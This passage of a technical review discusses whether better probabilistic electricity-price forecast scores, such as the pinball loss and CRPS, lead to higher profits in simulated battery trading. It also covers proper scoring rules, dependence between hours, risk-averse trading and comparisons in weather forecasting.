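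The paper reports that lower pinball losses tended to bring higher profits, and that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the lowest error and the highest average profit in every market. But its profit table contradicts the claim about profit for the day-ahead market, where gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, earned €29,472 and the random forest €22,968, averaged over seven pairs of quantiles.

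Most of this gap comes from the quantile pairs. Using only median forecasts, the trader earned €33,236 with one model and €32,897 with the other, a difference of 1%. Using the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, the trader earned €23,364 and €14,222, respectively. Wide pairs led to fewer trades because the trader compared a pessimistic selling price with a pessimistic buying price. The trader therefore makes fewer trades with a model that has wide intervals, even if its median forecasts are just as good.

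O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for electricity price forecasting*, compared seven ways of producing quantile forecasts for the same markets. Three of them use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from a model's past errors so that the interval contains the intended share of outcomes. The paper gives pinball scores for four underlying models but profits for only two, the random forest and gradient boosting, so the table below averages the scores of these two. The profits are averages over two trading strategies, one that makes a single purchase and a single sale per forecast period and one that trades frequently.

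| Method | Day-ahead pinball score | Day-ahead profit | Balancing pinball score | Balancing profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of quantile regression, EnbPI and SPCI | 3.54 | €19,430 | 12.79 | €10,574 |
| Quantile regression | 3.63 | €19,131 | 12.57 | €9,873 |
| Quantile regression on ordinary forecasts | 3.64 | €17,403 | 12.69 | €8,736 |
| Quantile regression on conformal forecasts | 3.64 | €17,342 | 12.65 | €9,492 |
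| Split conformal prediction | 3.76 | €16,821 | 12.94 | €4,952 |
| Sequential conformal prediction (SPCI) | 3.78 | €19,059 | 13.54 | €10,044 |
| Ensemble conformal prediction (EnbPI) | 3.79 | €18,869 | 13.45 | €9,725 |

In the day-ahead market, the method with the lowest pinball score earned the most, and the method with the second-lowest score came second. The method with the lower score earned more in 14 of the 20 pairs of methods with different scores. In the balancing market, it did so in only 10 of 21 pairs, no better than chance. SPCI had the worst pinball score there but the second-highest profit.

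In the balancing market, the combination earns the highest profit but ranks only fourth by pinball score on the two underlying models used in the trading test. It has the lowest pinball score in the paper's own averages, but those cover all four underlying models, including two weaker ones that the researchers left out of the trading test.

### Better scores without higher profits

Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, asked whether minimising the CRPS leads to the best trading decisions. They combined several German price forecasts in two ways. The first weighted every forecast equally. The second set the weights separately at each quantile level to minimise the CRPS, favouring forecasts that had done well in the past. They then traded on the combinations with a version of Uniejewski's strategy that skipped days when the trade did not look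 profitable. The test covered 554 days, from June 2019 to December 2020.

The best combination with CRPS-based weights was significantly more accurate than all the others, but it earned less than the same forecasts with equal weights. Equal weights also earned more in most of the other comparisons between the two weighting methods. Larger differences in accuracy did come with differences in profit. Combinations of neural networks that predicted a flexible, possibly skewed distribution had a lower CRPS than those that predicted a normal distribution, and earned more on average.

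Nitka and Weron's likely explanation is that equal weights did better at the lowest few percentiles. This became valuable when electricity prices fell sharply early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Those percentiles have little influence on the CRPS.

The simulated traders achieved a reported 80% to 96% of the maximum, on a scale where 0% is the worst possible result, a loss of €21,425, and 100% is the profit with perfect foresight, €13,587. Their actual profits therefore ranged from about €6,600 to €12,200, or 48% to 90% of the profit with perfect foresight. Always buying at hour 3 and selling at hour 19, a pair of hours chosen with hindsight, would have earned €8,048. The results cover five interval widths as well as different forecasts, so part of the range reflects the trading rule.

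*Trading on short-term path forecasts of intraday electricity prices. Part II* (Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron, 2023) reports a larger gap between score and profit. It simulates wind farms that had sold their expected output a day ahead and had to trade the difference once a better wind forecast became available. The German intraday market trades continuously, so the price of a given hour of electricity changes until shortly before delivery. The farms therefore had to decide when to trade, using forecasts made up of many possible price paths over ten consecutive periods.

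The researchers compared three models on 200 days in 2019. They scored the price paths with the energy score, which extends the CRPS from a single price to a whole path, and with several other measures. Lower is better for both scores in the table. The last column gives the range across Germany's four grid zones, where 0% is the worst possible timing and 100% is the best. Simple rules that used no forecast achieved about 50%.

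| Model | Energy score, daytime | Energy score, other hours | Variogram score, daytime | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression plus past errors | 6.21 | 5.17 | 37.72 | 60.5–63.8% |
| Neural network | 8.46 | 6.67 | 25.47 | 65.4–67.3% |
| Quantile regression | 9.33 | 7.02 | 37.05 | 61.2–63.3% |

The regression with past errors had a daytime energy score 27% lower than the neural network's, but the neural network earned more in all four zones. The variogram score in the table measures how well a model predicts price differences between periods, which is useful to a trader choosing when to trade. The neural network had the best variogram score, but the regression did slightly better on a version that gives less weight to large price differences, so we cannot conclude that variogram scores generally predict profit.

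The four zones also share the same prices and price forecasts and differ only in their wind output, so they are not four independent tests. In the zone of the grid operator TenneT, trading on the neural network's forecasts earned about €400 more over the 200 days than trading on the regression's, or €2 a day.

*Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (Chen, Lerch and colleagues, 2025) tests a neural network that generates price paths directly, on the same prices and test period. The network's statistical scores were competitive with those of the regression and quantile regression methods from the earlier comparison, and its profits were higher.

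Calibration does not reliably predict profit either. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) measured the coverage of eight models in Germany and Poland, meaning the share of prices that fell inside a prediction interval. It found no clear relation between how accurate a model's coverage was over all hours and how much the model earned with Uniejewski's strategy.

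The profit rankings also changed with market conditions. The two models that ranked last when German prices were more stable earned the most in the very volatile years 2021 and 2022, so a company that chose its model by profit in the stable years would have missed them. A simple method that adds past errors to a price forecast did very well in Germany until 2022, but poorly there in 2023, and poorly in Poland.

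### Coverage as a way to choose a model

Coverage was more useful when it included only the hours in which the battery traded. Serafin and Uniejewski simulated a German company that chose one of nine forecasting models each day by its performance over the previous 30 days. They compared several measures of performance, including pinball losses and coverage over all hours. They also counted the days on which both of a model's orders would have succeeded, with the auction price below its buy limit in its cheap hour and above its sell limit in its expensive hour.

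Choosing models by this last measure gave the highest profit per MWh for almost all interval widths between 50% and 98%. Among the pinball measures, the average over all hours and levels did best, especially for intervals between 50% and 70%.

The result makes sense because the measure records something that directly affects the trader. When only one order succeeds, the trader must place an unlimited order the next day, which may get a poor price. The average pinball loss, by contrast, includes errors in hours when the battery does nothing.

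But coverage in the trading hours is not a sound measure of forecast quality. The paper does not specify whether the best model has the highest coverage or the coverage closest to the intended rate. If it is the highest, a forecaster could get a perfect result with a buy limit of €1,000 and a sell limit of −€500. Both orders would always succeed, but the limits would contain no information, and the trader would in effect be trading without them. The pinball loss would penalise such forecasts heavily. Trading-hour coverage may work for choosing among models whose developers did not know they would be judged by it, but it would be a poor basis for paying forecasters.

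A 30-day window also provides little information about which model is best when intervals are wide. Suppose a model is calibrated, uses a 98% interval, and its errors in the two trading hours are independent. Both orders then succeed on about 98% of days, and they succeed on all 30 days in about 55% of windows. Several of the nine models would often tie for first place, and the paper does not describe how the researchers broke ties. They also did not test whether the differences in profit could be due to chance.

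### Trading rules, fees and price effects

A backtest measures how much a forecast would have earned under one trading rule, and changing the rule can affect profit more than changing the forecast. In the 2024 Irish study, the random forest earned €27,042 in the balancing market with the 0.5 and 0.7 quantiles but lost €215 with the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. In the day-ahead market, switching the random forest from the medians to the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles reduced its profit by €18,675, while the profits of the best and worst of the four models differed by €8,491 when all traded on their medians.

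Forecasts can also rank differently by total profit than by profit per MWh. Uniejewski, Maciejowska and colleagues, and Serafin and Uniejewski all report profit per MWh because different forecasts lead to different trading volumes. Suppose one model trades 1,000 MWh at a profit of €20 each and another trades 900 MWh at €21 each. The second earns 5% more per MWh but €1,100 less in total. It is the better choice only if each extra MWh costs more than €11 in fees and battery wear. In most of Maciejowska and colleagues' comparisons, the volumes differed less than in this example, because the trader makes up for a single missed order the next day.

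Most of these profits leave out fees, which can be large relative to what a small battery earns. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that registering and trading in both Irish markets costs €18,294 a year. In the day-ahead market, two of their four models earned less than that on average with the 1 MWh battery. Fixed fees do not change the ranking of the models, but they can make all of them unprofitable. Fees per MWh can change the ranking because they reduce profit most for the models whose forecasts lead to the most trading.

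In the simulations, trades also have no effect on prices. Maciejowska and colleagues consider this reasonable for a trade of 1 MWh, but a battery a hundred times larger would raise the price in the hour when it buys and lower it in the hour when it sells. It would have to spread its trades over several hours, so the second- and third-cheapest hours would matter too. The results also do not apply directly to today's German and Spanish auctions, because the tests used hourly prices and those auctions now trade in quarter-hours.

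Researchers also compare many variants, and the best one will look good partly by luck. Maciejowska and colleagues tested eight models at 25 interval widths, or 200 combinations for each market and period. The 3.5% gain in Spain comes from the most favourable interval width, which a trader would not have known in advance. If nine models were equally profitable in the long run, and the average daily profit of each had an independent standard error of €0.50, the most profitable would still appear to earn about €0.74 a day more than the average of the nine. It would be fairer to choose the model and interval width on one period and measure the profit on a later one. Marcjasz and colleagues did this for the width of their price bands, which they chose using profits from the previous 91 days.

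Reusing a test period causes a similar problem. The intraday studies by Marcjasz and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both took their prices and 200 test days from an earlier paper. This makes the models easy to compare, but the developers of each new model already know which methods worked on those days.

### How many days a profit comparison needs

Daily profits vary so much that even a backtest of several years may not show which of two good forecasts earns more. Suppose one forecast earns €1 a day more than another on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of €20. Over n independent days, the standard error of the average difference is 20/√n. For a difference of €1 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, we need

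2 × 20/√n = 1, so √n = 40 and n = 1,600.

That is almost four and a half years of daily trading. Even then, the measured difference would fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. For it to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the test would need about 3,200 days, or nearly nine years. If the true difference were €0.50, both test lengths would be four times as long.

A difference of €1 a day is realistic for this kind of battery. The highest profits in Uniejewski's test were about €43 for each cycle of buying and selling, so a 3.5% improvement is worth about €1.50. The standard deviation of €20 is an assumption, but it could easily arise, for example if two forecasts lead to the same trades on nine days out of ten and one earns about €63 more or less than the other on the tenth. In that case, the choice of forecast would affect profit on only about 160 days of a 1,600-day test.

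With the same standard deviation, two standard errors would be €2.83 a day over the 200 days of the intraday studies, €1.70 over Nitka and Weron's 554 days and €0.82 over Uniejewski's 2,377 days. The real figures depend on the battery, the market and how similar the forecasts are, and researchers can calculate them from the daily profits.

The days are usually not independent either. If the profit differences on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional day between them, the backtest needs 2,400 days instead of 1,600. If the profit difference has a standard deviation of €10 on half the days and €40 on the other half, the volatile half accounts for 94% of the variance, so the result mostly reflects those days. A longer record helps less if the market changes during it, as the German market did in 2021.

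Pinball losses can separate two models with much less data than profits can, because every hour and every quantile level contributes to the score. In Germany, Uniejewski's best method had an average loss of 5.782 and the next best had 5.785, a difference of 0.05%, yet a statistical test found a significant difference in their predictive ability. Uniejewski tested scores in this way but not profits, and so did Nitka and Weron. Without a test on profits, we cannot tell whether equal weights were more profitable than CRPS-based weights or were lucky in those 554 days. The same doubt applies to the cases in which the best-scoring forecast also earned the most.

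## Proof and simulation: whether trading profit is a sound measure of a forecast

Backtests use trading profit to judge forecasts, and Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, examine whether it is a suitable measure. They prove that the quantile-based trading strategy can earn more from a forecast that exaggerates uncertainty than from the true distribution. They also show that a battery's profit depends on only a small part of the forecast, and that quantile forecasts for single hours leave out information that a risk-averse trader needs.

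### When a forecast that is too wide earns more

Hirsch and Ziel simplify the strategy so that either both of the day's orders execute or neither does. In most of the backtests, one order could fail alone, and the trader then placed an unlimited order the next day. Those extra orders make the distribution of profits too complicated to analyse.

In one of the simulated markets, the price has a mean of €50 per MWh in the cheap hour and €100 in the expensive hour. The two prices are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of €10. Suppose the battery loses no energy and the trader sets the buy limit at the 0.75 quantile and the sell limit at the 0.25 quantile. One forecaster reports the true distribution, while another gets both medians right but doubles the standard deviation.

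| Forecast | Buy limit | Sell limit | Days with a trade | Profit per trade | Average profit per day | Pinball loss of each limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | €56.74 | €93.26 | 56% | €58.47 | €32.89 | 3.18 |
| Doubled spread | €63.49 | €86.51 | 83% | €53.52 | €44.45 | 3.78 |
| No limits | – | – | 100% | €50.00 | €50.00 | – |

The wider forecast has a 19% higher expected pinball loss at both levels, yet it earns 35% more. Hirsch and Ziel separate two effects of the wider limits. The battery accepts trades at less favourable prices, which costs 0.5625 × (58.47 − 53.52) = €2.78 a day, but it also trades on an additional 27% of days, which adds €14.34. The net gain is about €11.56 a day.

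Exaggerating the forecast earns more under this strategy here because the true forecast's limits reject profitable trades. If the trader raises the buy limit slightly above €56.74, the extra purchases cost about €56.74 each and the energy sells for €104.24 on average, so each extra trade earns about €47.50. When prices are independent, raising the buy limit keeps adding profit until the limit equals the average selling price in successful trades. The true 0.75 quantile would equal that price only by coincidence.

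A wider forecast is sometimes less profitable. Another simulated market has means of €90 and €100 and a standard deviation of €20, so many possible trades lose money. The best limits are 0.85 standard deviations from the medians, at about the 0.80 and 0.20 quantiles, and earn €15.36 a day. A trader who uses the 0.75 and 0.25 quantiles would earn this amount with a forecast whose spread is 26% too large. A trader who uses the 0.9 and 0.1 quantiles would need a spread 34% too small to earn it, and would earn only €14.42 with the true distribution. Profit from this strategy is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and whether it is higher for forecasts that are too wide or too narrow depends on the market and the chosen quantiles.

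These gains arise because the trader fixes the quantile levels in advance. In the first market, the limits from the doubled forecast are the 0.91 and 0.09 quantiles of the true distribution, so a trader with the true forecast could earn the same €44.45 by choosing those levels. A backtest that tries many interval widths, as Uniejewski's does, can reduce the problem by comparing each method at its own best width. This works well if a method overstates every spread by the same factor, but not if its errors vary from hour to hour.

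The loop order on the EPEX exchange, which Hirsch and Ziel mention, would avoid the problem. It links a purchase and a sale, and its execution depends on their combined cash flow instead of two separate price limits. If it executed whenever the pair made money, it would earn €16.98 a day in the second market, more than any pair of separate limits. The trader would need to choose the right hours but would not need a quantile forecast to set the limits.

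The proof does not cover the version of the strategy with unlimited follow-up orders. The incentive to exaggerate probably remains there, because follow-up orders can get poor prices, which gives the trader another reason to prefer wide limits that rarely fail. But the incentive may be reversed in the Irish backtests, where wide forecasts led to fewer trades.

### Very different forecasts with the same profit

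Hirsch and Ziel also examine a strategy without price limits, in which the trader chooses the hours with the highest expected profit and places unlimited orders. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about average profit, needs only the expected price for each hour, because profit is a sum of prices multiplied by amounts bought or sold. Le Roux-Tardif (2026) points out in *Price Information Is Not Enough* that the rest of the price distribution is then irrelevant.

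A battery that can charge fully in one hour and makes one trade a day needs even less from the forecast. It buys in the cheapest hour and sells in the most expensive later hour, so the forecast only has to identify these two hours. The example below has six hours and no energy losses. The two-hour battery has the same capacity but half the power, so it buys over two hours and sells over two hours.

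| | 1:00 | 3:00 | 5:00 | 17:00 | 19:00 | 21:00 | Median pinball loss | Profit, one-hour battery | Profit, two-hour battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | €40 | €30 | €50 | €80 | €90 | €70 | – | €60 | €50 |
| Forecast A | €85 | €30 | €35 | €40 | €90 | €86 | 9.7 | €60 | €40 |
| Forecast B | €30 | €40 | €50 | €80 | €90 | €70 | 1.7 | €50 | €50 |

Forecast A is badly wrong in four of the six hours, but the one-hour battery earns as much with it as with perfect foresight. Forecast B has a much lower pinball loss, but the battery earns €10 less with it because it swaps the two cheapest hours. With the two-hour battery, the swap makes no difference and forecast A loses €10. Hirsch and Ziel draw similar forecasts that are ideal for a one-hour battery but far from ideal for two- and four-hour batteries. A company that chooses its forecast by backtesting one battery may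 therefore need a different forecast if it buys a battery with a different duration.

Under risk-neutral trading with unlimited orders, no forecast can have a higher expected profit than the true distribution, so profit is a proper score. But it is not strictly proper, because many false forecasts have the same expected profit as the true distribution. Equal profits therefore do not show that two forecasts are equally accurate. This weakness is different from the one in the quantile-based strategy.

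Le Roux-Tardif measured how much the order of prices matters, using 939 days of French day-ahead prices from January 2024 to July 2026 and a 1 MW battery that holds 2 MWh. With perfect foresight it earned €61,100 a year. With only the average price for each month and hour, it earned €47,500, or 78% as much. The study then altered the actual prices in two ways:

- One trader knew the correct order of the day's prices but had arbitrary values between 0 and 100 in place of the prices themselves. The battery earned €59,700, which is 90% of the possible gain over the average profile.
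- Another trader had every price exactly right except that the cheapest and the most expensive had changed places. The battery earned €28,600, far less than with the average profile.

The results were similar for a four-hour battery, except that swapping the two extremes reduced the gain by less. The trader who knew only the order achieved 91% of the possible gain.

In another test, Le Roux-Tardif added random noise to the actual prices. When the noise had a standard deviation of €20, the resulting forecast had about half the typical error of the average profile, but the battery earned less with it than with the average profile. Independent noise is unusually harmful because it scrambles the order of prices in neighbouring periods. When errors persisted from one period to the next, as they do in real forecasts, they could be larger before the battery earned less than with the average profile.

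*When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (Falezza, 2026) reports the same pattern for intraday trading in German and Swiss battery markets from 2020 to 2025. Kendall's tau measures how well each forecast orders prices. It is 1 if every pair of periods is in the right order and 0 if the order is no better than random. Forecasts with a tau above roughly 0.85 to 0.95 earned up to 97–100% of the profit possible with perfect foresight. Using the previous day's prices as the forecast gave a tau near zero and earned 33%.

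However, forecasting prices in the right order is not always enough, because a trade must also cover its costs. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, give an example with a price cap of 10. The actual prices are 5 and then 10, the forecast is 7 and then 14, and buying and selling costs 4 in total. The predicted difference of 7 exceeds the cost, so the battery trades and earns 1. Lowering the impossible forecast of 14 to the cap before trading reduces the median pinball loss from 1.5 to 0.5. But the predicted difference is then only 3, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing, even though the forecast still puts the prices in the right order.

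Mukherjee and Panda also prove that raising every forecast by the same amount does not change the trading decisions for a battery that loses no energy and ends the day at its starting charge. If the battery loses 19% of the energy in each cycle, raising every forecast by €10 has the same effect on those decisions as adding €1.90 to the cost of each MWh bought.

### Dependence between hours

Hourly quantile forecasts describe each hour separately. They might show that the 4:00 price has a 10% chance of exceeding €80 and that the 20:00 price has a 10% chance of falling below €70, but not how often both happen on the same day. Electricity prices in different hours tend to rise and fall together, which affects the risk of buying in one hour and selling in another.

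Price limits work poorly when the two prices move together. Suppose again that the prices have means of €90 and €100 and the same standard deviation, but now the difference is exactly €10 every day. The trade carries no risk, and a trader without limits earns €10 a day. With the 0.75 and 0.25 quantiles as limits, the purchase fails on the quarter of days with the highest prices and the sale fails on the quarter with the lowest. The trader therefore completes the trade on only half the days and earns an average of €5 a day, even though every quantile forecast is perfect. In Hirsch and Ziel's simulations with correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, stronger correlation reduced both the number of trades and the profit.

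A risk-neutral trader without limits can ignore the dependence, because the expected difference between two prices is the difference between their expected values, but a risk-averse trader has to account for it. Two common measures of risk are value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall. Stated as profits, the value-at-risk at the 90% level is the amount that the day's profit should fall below on only 10% of days, and the CVaR is the average profit on those days. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that CVaR shows how severe the worst losses are, while value-at-risk does not.

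Suppose a trader can buy at an expected €60 and sell at an expected €90, and both prices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €20. If the prices are independent, the profit has a standard deviation of €28.3, a value-at-risk of −€6.2 and a CVaR of −€19.6. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation is €12.6, the value-at-risk is €13.8 and the CVaR is €7.8. Not trading has a CVaR of zero, so a trader who maximises CVaR will trade in the second case but not in the first. The hourly quantile forecasts and their pinball losses are the same in both cases. If the true correlation is 0.8, a trader who assumes independence gives up an average profit of €30 a day.

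Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, found signs of this effect in German day-ahead prices from 2022 to 2024. They simulated a 1 MWh battery with operating costs of €40 per MWh. The trader skipped a day if the predicted probability of a loss was too high, so the dependence between hours mattered. The table shows three of their seven forecasting methods.

| Method | CRPS of hourly prices | CRPS of predicted profits | Share of profit with perfect foresight |
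|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression with averaging, hours assumed independent | 16.23 | 16.08 | 81.0% |
| Forecast plus past errors from many random splits, with averaging | 16.42 | 14.32 | 85.5% |
| Forecast plus errors from the data used to fit it | 18.67 | 15.67 | 83.8% |

Quantile regression had the best hourly CRPS of the seven methods but earned less than the method with the worst CRPS. The other two methods in the table add a whole day of past errors at a time, so they preserve how errors in different hours occur together. The difference between the first two rows is about €3,000 over three years.

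Assuming independence may not explain the whole gap, because the two more profitable methods also used longer records to fit their price models. The researchers also report each method's profit at the loss threshold that worked best for it, which a real trader would not have known in advance. Without operating costs, the battery traded almost every day and the gap between the first two rows shrank to 2.3 percentage points. In that case, a simple forecast with no probabilities earned 90.4% of the profit with perfect foresight, close to the best method's 90.9%.

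The CRPS of the predicted profits matched actual profits better than the CRPS of the hourly prices did. A company can calculate the CRPS of its predicted profits by applying its trading rule to every predicted price path and scoring the resulting distribution of profits. The match was still imperfect, because two methods in the German test predicted profits slightly better than the method in the last row but earned less.

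### Seven models in the German market

Hirsch and Ziel compared seven models on German day-ahead prices from 27 December 2018 to 31 December 2023. Each day, every model produced 2,500 possible price paths for the next 24 hours. An optimiser then chose trades for a 10 MWh battery, either to maximise expected profit or to maximise CVaR at the 50%, 75% or 90% level. The 90% level represents a very risk-averse trader, who considers only the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. The battery took one, two or four hours to charge and could complete one or two cycles a day.

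The models were:

- climatology, which draws prices at random from past days;
- a naive model, which uses the prices from a week earlier plus past errors;
- two linear regressions, one with resampled past errors and the other with normally distributed errors;
- three versions of a distributional regression, which predicts the spread of each hour's price as well as its centre.

The three distributional regressions have the same hourly distributions, so their CRPS and all their pinball losses are equal. One treats the hours as independent, another uses the correlations between them, and the third uses separate correlations for each day of the week. Comparing them isolates the effect of dependence between hours more cleanly than Weron and Maciejowska could.

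When the trader maximised expected profit, the distributional regressions earned the most, consistent with their lower CRPS. When the trader maximised CVaR at the 75% or 90% level, the linear regression with resampled errors earned the most, although its CRPS was 26% higher. At the 50% level, a distributional regression with correlations again earned the most.

The table compares each model's CRPS with how often the battery's profit fell below the predicted value-at-risk at the 90% level. This should happen on 10% of days. The ranges cover the different battery configurations.

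| Model | CRPS | Days below the predicted value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 56.32 | 6–7% |
| Naive model | 29.24 | 40–43% |
| Linear regression, resampled errors | 13.53 | 32–33% |
| Linear regression, normal errors | 13.22 | 22–23% |
| Distributional regression, independent hours | 10.77 | 22–25% |
| Distributional regression, correlated hours | 10.77 | 16–19% |
| Distributional regression, correlations by weekday | 10.77 | 16–19% |

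The model with the highest profit under strong risk aversion breached its stated risk limit more than three times as often as intended. Its profit may have been high because it understated the risk. In the example with independent prices and an expected profit of €30, an accurate forecast gives a CVaR of −€19.6, so the trader stays out and earns nothing. A model that predicts half the true standard deviation of the profit gives a CVaR of €5.2, so the trader goes ahead and earns €30 a day on average. But the profit falls below the predicted value-at-risk of €11.9 on 26% of days instead of 10%. The second model earns more because it leads the trader to take risks that the trader wanted to avoid.

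Total profit is therefore a poor measure of a forecast when the trader has an objective other than maximizing profit. Even the true distribution can earn less on average than an overconfident forecast, because a risk-averse trader gives up some expected profit to reduce risk. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by the standard deviation of profit, did not solve the problem. Climatology had surprisingly high Sharpe ratios in the risk-averse tests because it led to very cautious trades with small but steady profits.

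Including correlations reduced the breaches from 22–25% to 16–19% of days without changing any hourly quantile. The extra breaches probably occurred because a risk-averse battery operator can divide purchases among several neighbouring hours, and assuming independence makes this look much safer than it is. For four hourly prices that each have a standard deviation of €20, the standard deviation of their average is €10 if they are independent and €19.2 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. In the earlier example, assuming independence had the opposite effect and made a trade look too risky.

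Even the best models breached their limits too often. This may be partly because the optimiser chooses the trades that look safest, and some look safe only because the model has underestimated their risk. A model could be well calibrated over all possible trades and still be overconfident about the ones the optimiser chooses.

CVaR is also difficult to score because no score for CVaR alone gives forecasters an incentive to report it honestly, although a score for CVaR and value-at-risk together can (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015, *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*). Value-at-risk is a quantile of profit, so the pinball loss can score it on its own. Hirsch and Ziel used both scores to compare how well all seven models predicted the risk of the trades each model had chosen, and tested whether another model did significantly better than the one that chose them.

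The distributional regressions predicted these risks best, whichever model had chosen the trades. Climatology also did surprisingly well on the trades chosen by the linear regressions, especially under strong risk aversion, although its CRPS for prices was more than four times theirs. A trader relying on the most profitable model could have learned from this check that the model's risk estimates were unreliable. The check covers only the hours in which the battery traded, so it does not show whether a better trade was available elsewhere.

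The trading rules also affected the comparison. Many backtests allow only one purchase and one sale a day. This restriction made no difference to profit for a risk-neutral one-hour battery. Under strong risk aversion, allowing up to 24 orders raised profits, most of all for climatology and the model with independent hours. The usual restriction therefore exaggerated the benefit of modelling dependence between hours and made the simplest model look worse than it was.

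### Consequences for the backtests

A higher profit under the quantile-based strategy does not prove that a forecast is closer to the true distribution. Nitka and Weron found that weights chosen to minimise the CRPS earned less than equal weights. This might reflect a weakness of the CRPS, or equal weights might have produced limits that happened to suit the strategy. Profit is also hard to interpret when it agrees with the score. Uniejewski's smoothing method widened intervals that had been too narrow and often earned more, but the gain could come from better calibration or simply from wider limits. The lower pinball loss supports the first explanation, while the profits are consistent with both.

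Researchers could check for this by rescaling a forecast's spread, as Gneiting and Raftery did to expose improper scores, and comparing the profits. If a well-calibrated forecast earns more when its spread is doubled, differences in profit between other forecasts may also come from their spread. Testing each forecast on batteries of several durations would reveal the kind of luck forecast A had in the example above.

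Despite the proof, a trader who intends to use exactly the tested rule and battery can still learn from a sufficiently long backtest which forecast would have earned the most, whatever the reason. That result may not hold for another battery or rule. Hirsch and Ziel consider profit most relevant when the application is stable, but they find a general score more useful when a company's assets may change. They expect forecasts with good strictly proper scores to do well across a range of decisions. This is plausible, but they do not prove it, and Patton's results show that imperfect forecasts can rank differently from one decision to another.

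Their data also provide some support for using the CRPS to choose a forecast. The distributional regressions had the best CRPS and earned the highest total profits under both risk-neutral trading and the quantile-based strategy, despite that strategy's flaws. However, the linear regressions earned more per MWh when the limits were close to the median. The support is also limited because the seven models contain only five different sets of hourly forecasts. The best CRPS was 19% lower than the next best, so this study does not show that a better score would bring more profit when scores differ by 1% or less, as they do in many backtests.

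Hirsch and Ziel recommend evaluating forecasts with proper scores, profit, and checks that match the trader's objective. In their German test, a very risk-averse trader who used profit alone would have selected the linear regression with resampled errors, and the breach rates would have revealed the problem.

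## Comparisons in weather protection, public health, stock control and investment

Researchers in other fields have also compared forecast scores with decision results. Two weather models with similar CRPS differed by more than 10% in the cost of frost decisions, but hardly at all in a task close to the newsvendor problem. Epidemic models ranked similarly by score and by usefulness over a whole winter, but less similarly in a single week. In a year-long investment competition, forecasting scores and returns were unrelated, though luck and how teams invested explain much of that result.

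### Frost, heat and wind

Raeth and Ludwig compared two systems that forecast the weather up to 15 days ahead. IFS ENS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, runs a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. ArchesWeatherGen is a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Raeth and Ludwig used 50 possible outcomes from each system for Europe in 2021 to simulate users who always choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

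In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants. The plants die at or below a threshold temperature, are unharmed at three degrees or more above it, and suffer partial damage in between. Frost damage costs the grower up to 10 × r, and unnecessary protection costs up to 10 × (1 − r), where r is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the threshold is 0°C and r is 0.6. Of the 50 outcomes, 20 are −1°C, 10 are 1.5°C and 20 are 5°C, so the expected damage is (20 + 10 × 0.5)/50 = 50%. The expected cost is 6 × 0.5 = 3 without protection and 4 × 0.5 = 2 with it. The grower protects the plants because protection is worthwhile whenever the expected damage exceeds 1 − r.

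This decision has a gradual threshold, and only the probabilities predicted for temperatures between 0 and 3°C affect it. Changing the 20 warm outcomes from 5°C to 15°C would change the CRPS but not the decision.

The two systems had similar CRPS for temperature forecasts fifteen days ahead. But the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower when the frost threshold was low and up to 11% higher when it was high. This pattern matches a Murphy diagram with crossing curves, so the type of decision can explain it.

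Raeth and Ludwig consider a general bias towards warm or cold forecasts an unlikely cause. Outcomes fell evenly across the predicted distributions at these horizons, and the models still differed in how well they predicted costs when both kinds of mistake cost the same. But the check for evenness pools all temperatures, so a model that is too warm on cold nights and too cold on mild ones could still pass it.

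The heat task has the same structure, with thresholds from 30 to 38°C. Ten days ahead, the machine-learning model had up to 9% lower costs at high thresholds, although the two models again had a similar CRPS. Its advantage was larger around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. In many central European locations, the temperature never came close enough to a 36°C threshold for the models to lead to different actions, so their costs were the same.

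### What the cost gap measures

Raeth and Ludwig also checked decision calibration using the cost gap, the difference between predicted and actual costs. In the frost example, the predicted cost of protection is 2, but the grower pays 4 at 5°C and nothing at −1°C, so the gap is 2 in both cases but in opposite directions. If the forecast is correct, these gaps cancel out over many such nights.

However, Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap for each forecast separately and then averaged the gaps, so that errors in opposite directions would not cancel. By this measure, even the correct forecast has an average gap of 1.6, because the temperature remains uncertain.

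The measure can also favour a false forecast. At the building site described earlier, protection costs £100 and an unprotected flood costs £1,000. If the chance of flooding is 8% every day, a manager with a correct forecast leaves the site unprotected, at an expected cost of £80. The gap between expected and actual cost is £80 on dry days and £920 on flood days, or about £147 on average. A forecast that rules out flooding leads to the same decision and the same actual costs, but its average gap is £80.

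The observed costs are therefore a better basis for choosing between the models. In the frost task, the two measures broadly agreed. The machine-learning model's gap was up to 19% smaller at low thresholds and up to 15% larger at high ones.

### Why the wind task differed less

In the third task, a wind farm either promises to deliver some multiple of 10% of its capacity or switches off. It earns more by promising more but pays a penalty for any shortfall. It can discard a surplus at no direct cost. If each promised unit earns 1 and each unit of shortfall costs 2, 3 or 4, the best promise is close to the 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25 quantile of output, respectively.

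The two models' costs differed only slightly. Raeth and Ludwig conjecture that this is because the task involves decisions across the whole range of output and penalises errors similarly throughout. Cost would then behave much like a general score such as the CRPS. The conjecture fits the newsvendor identity, in which every threshold has equal weight, but two models are too few to test it.

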